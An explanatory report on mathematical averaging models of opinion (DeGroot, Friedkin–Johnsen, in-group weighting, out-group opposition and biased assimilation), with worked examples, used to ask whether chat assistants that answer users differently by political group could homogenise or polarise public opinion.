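# Could chat assistants that react to users by group homogenise or polarise public opinion? What averaging models with in-group bias suggest

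## How averaging models describe opinion, and what counts as homogenised or polarised

Averaging models of opinion are mathematical models in which people repeatedly move to a weighted average of the views they hear. Psychologists, statisticians, economists and engineers have worked on them since the 1950s, mostly to find out when a group comes to agree and whose view it ends up with. In the classic models people listen to other people, but people now also put questions to AI chat assistants, whose answers may depend on the group a user belongs to, or seems to belong to.

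Suppose a left-wing user and a right-wing user each ask the same assistant every week whether recreational marijuana should be legal, and the assistant can tell their politics from what they have mentioned or how they word the question. It might give both the same answer, lean towards what each already thinks, or answer one and refuse the other. Both users also keep talking to friends and relatives, many of whom ask the same assistant. After a few years, the two users' opinions may be closer together or further apart than they would have been without the assistant. Averaging models can help work out which, provided the assistant is similar enough to the sources of influence they describe.

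### The DeGroot model

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces the basic model to the social psychologist John French and the statistician Morris DeGroot, after whom it is named. French wanted to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to influence the group's final opinion. DeGroot wanted a procedure by which experts with different probability estimates could agree on one.

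In the model an opinion is a number. Xia, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of a Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics Model with Biased Assimilation*, use the marijuana question as their illustration: 0 stands for total opposition to legalisation, 1 for total support. Each person also has a set of influence weights, the shares of their next opinion that come from each source, themselves included. A person's weights sum to 1. Write one person's weights in each row of a table and the result is the weight matrix, W. In every round each person multiplies each opinion by the weight they give it and adds up the products:

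x_i(t+1) = w_i1·x_1(t) + w_i2·x_2(t) + … + w_in·x_n(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and w_ij is the weight that i gives to j's opinion. Everyone updates at the same time, then repeats the process with the new opinions and the same weights.

A group of three people is enough to show how averaging works. The weights below come from Proskurnikov and Tempo's tutorial, but the names and starting opinions are invented.

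| Listener | Weight on Ann | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Ann opposes legalisation outright (0), Ben is mildly against it (0.3) and Cleo is strongly for it (0.9). In each round, Ann and Cleo each average their own opinion with Ben's, while Ben averages all three. After the first round, Ann is at 0.15, Ben at 0.4 and Cleo at 0.6. After the second, they are at 0.275, 0.383 and 0.5. The distance between Ann and Cleo halves each round, from 0.9 to 0.45 to 0.225 and so on. All three converge to 0.386, although Ann and Cleo never hear each other.

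That figure is a weighted average of the three starting opinions, with weights of 2/7 for Ann, 3/7 for Ben and 2/7 for Cleo. Ben has the largest weight because both of the others listen to him. If Ben and Cleo had swapped starting opinions, the group would have settled at 0.471.

Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain why people reach agreement. As long as people differ, someone at the low end of the range must be listening to someone higher up, and someone at the high end to someone lower down. Averaging can't move anyone outside the existing range, so the range can only narrow toward agreement.

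Two conditions have to hold. The network must be connected, meaning that a chain of listening leads from any person to any other. If two circles of people listen only to their own members, each circle settles on its own view. The network must also be aperiodic. A loop is a chain of listening that returns to the person it started from, and in an aperiodic network the lengths of the loops, counted in steps, have no common divisor larger than 1. Loops are harmless in themselves, and Ann and Ben form one by listening to each other. Golub and Jackson give an example of a periodic network in which two people each adopt the other's opinion and keep nothing of their own. Its only loop has two steps, and the pair swap views forever. A connected network is aperiodic if at least one person gives some weight to their own current opinion.

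Neither condition depends on the size of the weights. Proskurnikov and Tempo stress that convergence depends only on who listens to whom. So people who give their own group more weight than the other group still reach agreement, but later, as long as they give the other group some weight.

### Anchoring

Universal agreement is an awkward prediction for politics, since people who talk to each other for decades still disagree. The psychologist Robert Abelson saw this problem as early as 1964, as Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) recall in *Understanding Polarization*. So many models ended in universal agreement that he wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the divided communities that field studies kept finding.

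The simplest thing to assume is that people never quite let go of where they began. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added this to the DeGroot model in the 1990s. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model a person's next opinion has two parts:

next opinion = (1 − λ) × (weighted average of opinions heard) + λ × (starting opinion)

The number λ is the strength of anchoring. At λ = 0 the rule is DeGroot's, and at λ = 1 the person never moves. (Notation varies. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) has the same rule with θ for stubbornness, while Proskurnikov and Tempo use λ for the opposite quantity, openness to influence.)

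If Ann, Ben and Cleo each have an anchor of λ = 0.2, Cleo's first step takes her to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 instead of 0.6. The three settle at about 0.25, 0.37 and 0.55, so a fairly weak anchor preserves a good deal of disagreement. The distance between Ann and Cleo stops shrinking at 0.30, a third of what it was.

Proskurnikov and Tempo also describe the rule as giving each person an extra adviser who always holds that person's starting opinion. The anchor is then one more source in an ordinary DeGroot average.

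*Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) attributes lasting disagreement mainly to a lack of communication in the DeGroot model and to attachment to initial opinions, or anchoring, in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. It cites empirical work in favour of the second explanation. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), surveying the field, lists other models in which people influence one another only if their opinions are already close, which can leave several clusters, and models that add a force pushing opinions apart. Moving away from the other group, or preferring congenial evidence, can produce harsher divisions than anchoring does. But anchoring is the smallest change that produces lasting disagreement, and it matters for the two users. In a connected network without anchors, disagreement dies out by itself, so an assistant that gave everyone the same answer could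 change only how fast people agree and what opinion they settle on. With anchors, some disagreement lasts, and the assistant can shrink or widen it.

### Spread, gap, dislike and accuracy

In this report, opinions count as homogenised if they are less spread out than they would have been without the assistant, and as polarised if the gap between two groups' average opinions is larger than it would have been. *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026) also measures opinion polarisation by this gap.

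Both definitions compare opinion with and without the assistant at the same date. Comparing opinion before and after the assistant arrives would mislead, because opinions in averaging models converge even without an assistant. Suppose the gap between left and right on marijuana is 0.6 today, and ordinary conversation alone would cut it to 0.3 in five years. With the assistant, it falls only to 0.4. Surveys taken before and after would show convergence, even though the assistant has polarised opinion by 0.1. Nobody can observe the world without the assistant, so an experiment's control group or a model has to stand in for it.

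Spread and gap can change independently. The table shows three left-wing and three right-wing users in a world without the assistant and in three invented worlds with it.

| World | Left-wing users | Right-wing users | Range within each group | Gap | Standard deviation of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
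| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

In world A, each group has lost all its internal variety, but the groups are the same distance apart as before. The standard deviation of the whole population, a common measure of spread, barely changes. In world B, the groups have come together, and the variety within each is unchanged. In world C, each group has become uniform and the groups have also moved apart, so it is correct to say both that the assistant homogenised opinion and that it polarised opinion. Anyone making a claim about homogenisation therefore has to specify whose opinions they mean.

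Some scholars would also call world A polarised. Mehlhaff, in *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization*, treats polarisation as difference between groups combined with similarity inside them. On that view, camps become more polarised as they tighten, even if the distance between them stays the same. Musco, Ugander and colleagues (2021), in *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics*, show that the choice of measure can change which set of opinions counts as more polarised. They compare six people spaced evenly from −1 to 1 with six people in two clusters, three at −0.5 and three at 0.5. The evenly spaced opinions have the larger variance (2.8 against 1.5, as they compute it), but the two clusters score higher on a standard index of how two-humped a distribution is (1 against 0.58). The gap between group averages, like the variance, is larger for the evenly spaced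 opinions, at 1.2 between their lower and upper halves against 1.0 between the two clusters.

The same team ran the DeGroot model on two real Facebook friendship networks and two artificial ones. In all four, the standard deviation of opinion fell, as it must in this model, but the average share of a person's contacts on their side of the mean rose. Musco and colleagues conclude that the problem others have blamed on the model may lie in the definition of polarisation. This view has some merit, but under a measure that ignores the absolute size of disagreement, people who barely differ will count as two hostile camps. It seems safer to track the gap between groups and the spread within them separately than to combine them into one index. Bramson and colleagues distinguish nine senses of polarisation and judge each model by which of them it can produce.

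Real populations show this separation too. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, placed 2.13 million survey respondents in 155 countries on five political dimensions and measured how widely opinion was spread within each country. They also compared six pairs of groups, such as old and young, richer and poorer, and women and men, and found that the gaps between them were typically less than a quarter of a country's internal spread. Political camps can be further apart than demographic groups, but camps that disagree on one question may not disagree on the next. Across the 96 countries where they could test it, the median correlation between a person's social and economic positions was 0.01, compared with 0.54 in the United States. An assistant that guesses a user's economic views from their social views will often be right in the United States, but little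 better than chance in the typical country.

Disagreement is also different from dislike of the other side, which researchers call affective polarisation. *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026) lists the usual measures: "feeling thermometers" on which people rate their warmth towards each group, ratings of character traits, and questions about willingness to mix with the other side. On a thermometer, someone who gives their own party 80 degrees and the other party 30 scores 50, and the population's score is the average of these differences.

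The two kinds of polarisation are somewhat connected. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) proves that if people's animosity grows with their distance from the other group's average member, then a shift of opinion away from the boundary between the groups raises animosity overall. The reverse need not hold. In an experiment reported in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a condition built on agreement from the out-group lowered affective polarisation by 4.8 points on the study's scale, with a standard error of 1.1. Attitude polarisation showed no clear change, with an estimate of −0.7 and a standard error of 0.9. The averaging models described above include opinions and weights but not feelings, so they can't predict affective polarisation without a further assumption linking animosity to differences of opinion.

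Agreement does not imply accuracy. Golub and Jackson study questions that have a true answer, with each person starting from the truth plus a random error. In a large society, the consensus comes close to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero as the society grows. If everyone listens only to one person, they all adopt that person's error. How fast a society agrees has no bearing on whether it is right. For the two users, the question of whether legalising marijuana increases teenage use has a true answer, but the question of whether it should be legal may not.

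### The argument by analogy

The case for expecting assistants to reshape public opinion in the way that groups in these models do runs as follows.

1. People form their opinions by averaging what they hear.
2. Group membership changes the weights that listeners give to speakers, or the messages that speakers give to listeners.
3. A chat assistant is one more source in the average.
4. The assistant's reactions to the same question differ by the user's group.
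5. So the assistant shifts the long-run pattern of opinion, within groups and between them.

The first premise has some experimental support. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that researchers have validated the Friedkin–Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups. Those results may not extend to a whole country, or to weekly exchanges with software instead of group discussions.

Two mechanisms share the second premise, but the models treat them very differently. A left-wing listener may discount a right-wing neighbour who says the same thing to everybody, which changes the weights in the matrix W. Or the neighbour may tell left-wing listeners one thing and right-wing listeners another. The DeGroot formula cannot represent this, because person j has one opinion, x_j, in each round, and everyone who listens to j hears the same opinion. An assistant whose answers depend on the user's group behaves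 in the second way, so it has to be modelled as several sources, one for each group, and results about biased listeners do not automatically carry over.

Models usually represent the third premise with a reliance weight, β, the share of a user's next opinion that comes from the assistant. If β is 0.1, a user whose own view and friends' views average 0.2 moves to 0.23 after receiving an answer of 0.5. Modellers have long allowed for sources that influence people without being influenced by them. *An energy-based interaction model for population opinion dynamics with topic coupling* (Noorazar, Sottile and Vixie, 2016) mentions news and propaganda outlets as the obvious cases. But an assistant that adapts its answer to the user is, in a sense, influenced by that user. And if it refuses to answer, there is no number to average.

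The fourth premise is a factual claim about particular products, which audits can check. The fifth does not specify the direction of the effect. Under these premises, an assistant could draw the two users together, drive them apart, or have an effect too small to find. Which of these happens depends on what it tells each user and how much weight they give it. Since the premises can fail independently, the following sections test them one at a time, beginning with the premise that listeners favour their own group.

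## Giving one's own group more weight slows agreement

The left-wing and right-wing users talk to each other, but each may take people on the other side less seriously than their own friends. This is in-group weighting, the mildest form of group bias, in which people always give the other group some weight, but less than their own group. Its effects are easiest to see in a population that has no assistant yet.

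### The two-group calculation

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Everyone gives a share c of their influence weight to the other group and the remaining 1 − c to their own, counting their own current opinion as part of their group's share. The number c is the cross-group weight. At c = 0.5 people listen to both groups equally, and in-group weighting means any c between 0 and 0.5. If L and R are the average opinions of the left-wing and right-wing groups, one round of averaging gives:

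new L = (1 − c)·L + c·R

new R = c·L + (1 − c)·R

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves:

new gap = (1 − 2c) × old gap

Adding the two lines gives L + R again, so the midpoint stays fixed and the groups converge on it. If they start at 0.8 and 0.2 on legalising marijuana, with c = 0.1, they move to 0.74 and 0.26 in the first round, and the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.48. After three rounds it is 0.31. With c = 0.01, they move only to 0.794 and 0.206 in the first round, and the gap takes about 34 rounds to halve.

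| Cross-group weight c | Gap multiplied each round by | Rounds to halve the gap | Rounds to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 34 | 114 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 346 | 1,150 |

For small c, the gap takes about 0.35/c rounds to halve, so giving the other group a tenth of the weight makes halving take about ten times as long. The gap still goes to zero in every row of the table, as it does whenever c is above zero.

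### Homophily and the speed of learning

The same formula appears in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics* (Golub and Jackson, 2011), which studies much larger and messier networks. Homophily is the tendency to associate disproportionately with people like oneself. In the model, links form at random, but two people from the same group are more likely to be linked than two from different groups. Everyone then repeatedly adopts the average opinion of their contacts.

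In Golub and Jackson's model, people trust all their contacts equally, so the bias lies in whom they know. Bias in how much they trust each contact would affect the gap between the groups in the same way. A left-wing user with ten equally trusted friends, one of them right-wing, has a cross-group weight of 0.1. So does a left-wing user with five friends on each side who gives each right-wing friend a ninth of the weight of a left-wing one. Golub and Jackson prove their results only for equal trust. They conjecture that similar results hold for unequal trust, but expect a proof to be hard.

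Their main theorem concerns consensus time, the number of rounds until opinions are within a small distance of their common limit, starting from the least favourable opinions. In a large network of n people it is approximately

log(n) / log(1/h)

where h measures homophily and, for two equal groups, equals 1 − 2c. The approximation is good to within a factor of two. For 1,000 people it gives about 31 rounds when c is 0.1 and about 342 when c is 0.01. Population size matters much less: with 10,000 people both figures rise by only a third.

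The theorem reduces a whole network to a few group-level numbers because opinions within each group converge almost at once. Golub and Jackson show that in a large network of this kind, nearly all the disagreement left after one round is between groups. An averaging population with strong in-group weighting therefore spends a long time with opinions uniform within each group but still far apart between groups. On measures that combine difference between groups with similarity within them, the population would look more polarised after the first round than at the start, even though the gap between groups has narrowed.

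The number of contacts people have hardly affects how quickly they agree. If everyone doubles their circle of friends but keeps the same mix of groups, consensus takes as long as before, because the weight on each group is unchanged. By contrast, a rumour that spreads to anyone with one informed friend travels faster when people have more links, and homophily makes almost no difference to its speed. Golub and Jackson conclude that if communication technology makes contact easier and people use it to find others like themselves, they may talk more and agree more slowly.

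### Biases that still end in agreement

So far each person's weights have been fixed. Real listeners might discount the other side more on some questions than others, or become more receptive as the two sides draw closer. Paz, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Consensus in Models for Opinion Dynamics with Generalized-Bias*, show that agreement survives a wide range of such habits. In their model a person moves towards each contact by the usual influence weight times a bias factor:

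x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + sum over contacts j of w_ij · α_ij · (x_j(t) − x_i(t))

The bias factor α_ij lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on everybody's current opinion. A factor of 1 is ordinary averaging, and a factor of 0.5 halves the contact's pull. Everyone converges to the same opinion under four conditions:

- The network is connected, as in the DeGroot model.
- The bias factors vary continuously with opinions, so a tiny change of opinion never causes a sudden jump in how much someone listens.
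- No bias factor is zero while the two people still disagree.
- Each person applies a factor below 1 to at least one contact, which leaves them some weight on their own current opinion and so keeps the network aperiodic.

In their worked example, six people debate whether free markets promote prosperity. Progressives and conservatives give full weight to their own side and half weight to the other, and the weights change gradually across the moderates in between. The starting opinions run from 0 to 1, and all six end up near the middle.

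The third condition excludes listeners who ignore anyone whose view is too far from their own. With such listeners, separate clusters of opinion can last, though favouring one's own group does not necessarily increase division. In *The Effect of In-Group Favoritism on the Collective Behavior of Individuals' Opinions*, Alizadeh, Cioffi-Revilla and Crooks (2015) simulated people who ignore or reject distant views but tolerate larger differences with members of their own group. The model produced fewer clusters and fewer extremists with this extra tolerance than without it. The theorem also excludes people who move away from a group they dislike, as in Eger (2018), *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds*, because moving away requires a negative factor.

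Paz and colleagues prove that the groups eventually agree, but they put no limit on how long this takes. Suppose a fifth of what people hear comes from the other group, and they apply a bias factor of 0.001 to all of it. The proof's conditions all hold, and the effective cross-group weight is 0.0002. The gap between the groups would take about 1,730 rounds to halve, which is 33 years at one round a week.

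### Whose view prevails

In-group weighting can also change what people end up agreeing on. Two equal groups with equal bias meet halfway, but groups are seldom equal. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a network of two "islands", a majority and a minority, as its baseline before adding an AI system. For example, the majority could be twice the size of the minority, with links within a group four times as likely as links across groups.

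For every minority member there are two majority members. A person in the majority therefore has links to the two groups in the proportion 2 × 4 to 1 × 1, or 8 to 1. For a person in the minority the proportion is 2 × 1 to 1 × 4, or 2 to 4. Dividing by the totals gives the 2 × 2 weight matrix:

| Listener | Weight on the majority | Weight on the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Majority member | 8/9 | 1/9 |
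| Minority member | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Let s be the majority's share of the consensus, meaning the weight that its average starting opinion carries in the final one. The minority's share is 1 − s. One more round of averaging cannot change the consensus, so the shares must be the same after passing through the matrix:

s = (8/9)·s + (1/3)·(1 − s)

This simplifies to s = 3(1 − s), so s = 0.75. The majority makes up two-thirds of the population, but its initial views have three-quarters of the weight in the consensus. If the majority starts at 0.8 on marijuana and the minority at 0.2, they settle at 0.65. If everyone's starting opinion had equal weight, they would settle at 0.60.

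Majority members have extra influence because they have more links. Both groups favour their own members to the same degree, but a majority member has more of their own kind to befriend. In the units above, each majority member has 9 links and each minority member has 6. People with more links have more listeners, and in these networks a person's influence on the consensus is proportional to their number of links. With two majority members for each minority member, the majority has 18 links for every 6 the minority has, so its share of the influence is again three-quarters. Stronger homophily increases the distortion only up to a point. The majority's share is 0.78 when within-group links are ten times as likely as cross-group ones, and it stays below 0.8 however high that ratio goes.

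This result depends on how the bias arises. For any two groups, the majority's share of the consensus is the weight the minority gives the majority divided by the sum of the weights the two groups give each other. Here that is 1/3 divided by 4/9, or 3/4. A group therefore gains influence when the other group gives it more weight or when it gives the other group less. If each group gave the other a weight of 0.1 regardless of size, each would determine half the consensus, which is more than the minority's share of the population. So in-group weighting favours the majority when it results from whom people meet, but it can favour the minority when people decide directly how much to trust each side.

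### Agreement that takes decades

One objection is that agreement in the distant future is no use to people who disagree now. If two groups need 30 years to halve their differences on marijuana, a politician, pollster or worried citizen would be right to call them divided. Golub and Jackson accept much of this. They study how fast opinions converge because in many settings people may never fully agree, so what matters is how close they get in the time available.

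A society that is certain to agree on the right answer eventually can still vote for the wrong one in the meantime. Golub and Jackson analyse a society that must vote on a question with a true answer, and their formulas can be illustrated with an example. Suppose a majority group makes up 70 per cent of the population, and 45 per cent of the majority and 95 per cent of the minority start out with the right answer. Overall, 60 per cent are right, so an immediate vote gives the right answer. Now suppose people talk before voting, with majority members giving the minority a weight of 0.03 and minority members giving the majority 0.07. After one round, everyone in the majority has moved close to their own group's average, which favours the wrong answer, and the wrong answer wins by 70 to 30. By the fourth round, a vote would give the right answer again. If both cross-group weights are a tenth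 as large, that takes until round 41.

The model doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so 41 rounds could be months or decades. With c = 0.01, the gap halves in eight months if a round is a week, and in 34 years if it is a year. People probably don't revise their view of marijuana every time the subject comes up, so we can't simply count conversations to get the number of rounds. Surveys could be used to estimate the speed instead. In the two-group model, the logarithm of the gap falls in a straight line, and Golub and Jackson point out that one can infer the homophily from the line's slope and the initial disagreement from its starting point.

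In polls they cite from October 2004, 47 per cent of Republicans and 9 per cent of Democrats believed that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. By March 2006 the figures were 41 and 7 per cent, so the gap had shrunk from 38 points to 34. At that rate it would halve in eight or nine years, but two polls cannot establish a trend, and a gap two points wider in 2006 would double the estimate. Averaging between the parties alone should also have raised the Democrats' figure towards the Republicans'. It fell, so something else, perhaps the news, was moving both groups.

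In *Does Homophily Predict Consensus Times?*, Golub and Jackson (2012) simulated averaging on 82 friendship networks from American high schools, with 48,065 students. Homophily by school year, sex and race accounted for just over half the variation in a rescaled measure of consensus time. They had to drop two further schools where consensus took several thousand rounds, too long to compute precisely. The study shows that a few group-level figures can predict how a simulation will run on a real network. As they stress, it does not test whether students form opinions by averaging.

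Whether in-group weighting "predicts polarisation" depends on the comparison. The gap between the groups never grows over time and eventually disappears, but until then it is larger than it would have been if people had listened to both sides equally. Two groups that begin 0.6 apart are still 0.3 apart after 34 rounds with c = 0.01, whereas with equal listening (c = 0.5) they agree after the first round. The safest prediction is that the less two groups listen to each other, the wider the gap will be at any date before they agree.

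Even the promise of eventual agreement needs people to let go of their starting opinions. If they are anchored with strength λ, the gap settles at

λ / (1 − (1 − λ)(1 − 2c)) × initial gap

With λ = 0.1 and an initial gap of 0.6, the lasting gap is 0.21 when c is 0.1 and 0.51 when c is 0.01. Anchored groups that give each other's opinions very little weight therefore keep most of their disagreement permanently, even though every weight is positive and neither group is trying to move away from the other.

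## Opposing the other group, or favouring congenial evidence, can make division last

In the models so far, people move at least slightly towards everyone they listen to. But a left-wing user who hears that right-wing neighbours want marijuana banned might take that as a reason to support legal marijuana more strongly. This out-group opposition can change where opinions end up as well as how long they take to get there. Reading mixed evidence as support for one's own view can have the same effects, even when groups play no part.

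### Moving towards the opposite opinion

Eger (2013), in *Opinion dynamics and wisdom under out-group discrimination*, adds opposition to the DeGroot model. People follow their in-group as before, but move towards the inverse of what their out-group thinks:

x_i(t+1) = sum over in-group members j of w_ij · x_j(t) + sum over out-group members j of w_ij · D(x_j(t))

The weights are still positive and sum to 1. The deviation function D turns an out-group member's opinion into the one the listener moves towards. The simplest version is soft opposition, D(x) = −x, on a scale from −1 to 1 with 0 as the neutral point. Someone who hears 0.6 from the other group moves towards −0.6, and someone who hears 0.1 moves towards −0.1.

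With two equal groups and a cross-group weight of c, the group averages follow

new L = (1 − c)·L − c·R

new R = (1 − c)·R − c·L

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L − R, so the gap never changes. Adding them gives (1 − 2c) × (L + R), so the midpoint between the groups moves to neutral. Under in-group weighting, by contrast, the midpoint stayed put and the gap shrank.

Suppose the groups start at 0.6 and −0.2, which would be 0.8 and 0.4 on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. With c = 0.1, they move to 0.56 and −0.24, then to 0.528 and −0.272, and settle at 0.4 and −0.4. The gap stays at 0.8 throughout, so opposition preserves the division without widening it. The groups are still more polarised than they would have been if they had given each other the same weight without opposition, which would have reduced the gap to 0.09 after ten rounds.

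The first group moved towards the second, from 0.6 to 0.56, because the inverse of −0.2 is 0.2, a milder opinion than its own. Moving towards the inverse of an opinion is therefore different from moving away from that opinion. If each group backed away from the other by a tenth of the distance between them, the gap would grow by a fifth every round until opinions reached the ends of the scale.

Soft opposition cannot take anyone further from neutral than the most extreme person was at the start, but it can widen the gap between groups of different sizes. When people give each other equal weight, Eger's formula for the final opinions reduces to an average of everyone's starting opinion, with the signs reversed for one camp. If the group at 0.6 is three times as large as the group at −0.2, the average is (3 × 0.6 + 0.2)/4 = 0.5. The groups end at 0.5 and −0.5, and the gap grows from 0.8 to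 1. If the group at −0.2 is three times as large instead, they end at 0.3 and −0.3, and the gap shrinks to 0.6.

Eger also proves more generally, for other deviation functions, that a society in which some people oppose others can settle on a shared opinion only if it is neutral for everyone who opposes someone, meaning that their deviation function leaves it unchanged. If no such opinion exists, disagreement lasts forever, whatever opinions people start with. In one of Eger's examples, six people in four groups all begin at 0.25 and still drift apart. One group treats any outsider's opinion as evidence for 1, another treats it as evidence for −1, and a third halves it.

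The groups may also disagree about which opinion is neutral. Suppose left-wing users place the neutral point at 0.1 and right-wing users at −0.1. Each round, each group moves a tenth of the way (c = 0.1) towards the mirror image of the other's opinion around its own neutral point. The gap then grows by 0.04 every round until one group reaches the end of the scale.

### What one friendship does to two hostile camps

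For soft opposition, Eger works out what happens in every connected, aperiodic network in which people give no weight to their own current opinion and ties are mutual, meaning that two people give each other the same weight and either both follow or both oppose. There are three possible outcomes:

- If people form two camps, with only friendly ties inside each camp and only hostile ties between them, the camps settle at opposite opinions, a and −a.
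- If people oppose members of their own camp and follow the other camp, opinions can swing back and forth forever. Two equal groups at 0.4 and −0.4 would swap places every round.
- In any other network, everyone ends up neutral.

The first result can be shown by reversing the sign of every opinion in one camp, which turns hostile ties between the camps into friendly ones. The network is then an ordinary DeGroot network, which reaches agreement. In the example, −0.2 becomes 0.2, the two groups agree on 0.4, and restoring the original signs gives 0.4 and −0.4. Claudio Altafini, a control theorist, had already analysed such networks using negative weights, and Eger's proof relies on one of his results. In research on these signed networks, a network that divides neatly into two such camps is called "balanced".

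A single friendship between the camps breaks the balance. If a left-wing user follows one right-wing friend, most right-wing users still push left-wing opinion towards the inverse of their own, but the friend pulls it towards the right-wing view, which partly cancels the push. No relabelling can then make all the ties friendly, so Eger's theorem implies that both camps eventually become neutral.

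How quickly this happens depends on how many such friendships there are. Suppose a share f of the weight that people give the other group goes to friends there, and the rest goes to people they oppose. Then

new gap = (1 − 2cf) × old gap

The gap closes as if the hostile ties did not exist and the cross-group weight were only cf. With c = 0.1 and f = 0.1, it takes 34 rounds to halve. With the same c but only one friendship between two groups of 50, which is one tie out of 2,500, it takes about 8,700 rounds, or 167 years at one round a week. In a large population, a few friendships rule out permanent division but barely reduce it within anyone's lifetime.

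Few real populations are likely to be perfectly balanced. Della Lena and Merlino (2022), in *Group Identity, Social Learning and Opinion Dynamics*, cite a 1968 study of a monastery where the monks' likes and dislikes formed two cliques, but this may not hold for a whole country. Eger concedes that requiring exact balance may seem odd, since small quarrels within groups and friendships between members of opposing groups are probably normal in large populations.

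Eger attributes the fragility to treating opinions as points on a continuous scale. In the discrete version of the model, people choose from a fixed set of answers by weighted majority vote and count each out-group answer as a vote for its opposite. A left-wing user who gives 0.9 of the weight to friends who would vote yes, and 0.1 to a right-wing friend who would vote no, still votes yes. The right-wing friend's influence is too small to change the answer, so it never accumulates. In the same network, support for legalisation might therefore drift towards neutral on a scale from −1 to 1 but stay divided in a yes-or-no vote.

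In the continuous version, the strength of opposition also has to be exactly right for the gap to stay constant. Eger notes that opinions usually grow without limit if people exaggerate the inverse of what they hear, and fade to neutral if they tone it down. With c = 0.1, moving towards −1.1x instead of −x doubles the gap in 70 rounds, while moving towards −0.9x halves it in 69.

### When opposing groups also hear the truth

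Della Lena and Merlino study questions that have a true answer. They take a balanced signed network and add an unbiased source that gives everyone this answer. People then average their own group's opinions, the inverse of the other group's opinions, and the true answer. Because the source keeps influencing everyone, starting opinions have no effect in the long run.

In their simplest example, the true answer is 1, and each of four people gives a weight of one fifth to the source and to every person, including themselves. Without opposition, all four would learn the truth. If they are split into two groups of two that oppose each other, the in-group and out-group terms cancel and everyone settles at 1/5, so opposition here produces a shared error and no polarisation.

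With one person against three, the lone member ends at −1/5 and the majority at 3/5. The lone member's opponents are fairly close to the truth, so reacting against them moves the lone member away from it.

Better information for one side can then harm the other. If the lone member raises the weight on the source from a fifth to a half, that person's opinion moves closer to the truth, from −1/5 to 5/11, but the opinions of the three others fall from 3/5 to 3/11. The average opinion falls from 0.40 to 0.32, further from the truth. An assistant that gave everyone the same accurate answer would correspond to this source, but users who opposed one another strongly enough might still not learn the truth.

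### Reading mixed evidence as support

Opposition requires people to know which group a speaker belongs to. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, propose a mechanism that depends only on what people already think. It is based on biased assimilation, the tendency to accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper reported that people on opposite sides of an issue became more extreme after seeing the same inconclusive evidence.

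To model this, Dandekar and colleagues return to the scale from 0 to 1 and treat an opinion of 0.7 as 0.7 units of support for one side and 0.3 for the other. Let s be the average opinion of a person's contacts, and w the weight on the person's own opinion when the contacts' weights add up to 1. The rule is then

x_i(t+1) = (w·x_i + x_i^b · s) / (w + x_i^b · s + (1 − x_i)^b · (1 − s))

When the bias parameter b is 0, the rule is ordinary averaging. When b is 1, a person at 0.8 multiplies their contacts' support for legalisation by 0.8 and their contacts' opposition by 0.2. The table shows how two people respond to balanced contacts (s = 0.5) when w = 1.

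| Bias b | Person at 0.8 moves to | Person at 0.2 moves to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

The same balanced evidence halves the gap between unbiased people, leaves it unchanged at b = 1 and widens it at b = 2.

Dandekar and colleagues then put this rule into a network of two equal groups whose starting opinions mirror each other, such as 0.8 and 0.2, with no weight on people's own opinions. They state their thresholds in terms of how much likelier links are within groups than between them, but in terms of the cross-group weight the conditions are simple. If b is below 2c, everyone agrees at 0.5. If b is between 2c and 1, the groups settle at two different opinions. If b is 1 or more, one group goes all the way to 1 and the other to 0. For c = 0.1, this gives:

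| Bias b | Where groups starting at 0.8 and 0.2 end up |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 and 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| 1 or more | 1 and 0 |

In the middle range, the final opinions don't depend on how far apart the groups began. With b = 0.25, groups that start at 0.6 and 0.4 also end at 0.81 and 0.19, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.62.

Dandekar and colleagues conclude that homophily alone cannot polarise a society. They prove that ordinary averaging never increases the total disagreement between people who are linked, however strongly people prefer others like themselves. They note that this measure leaves out pairs who are not linked, and that averaging can increase the total disagreement over all pairs. They also compare opinions before and after averaging, so homophily could still leave the groups further apart than they would have been without it.

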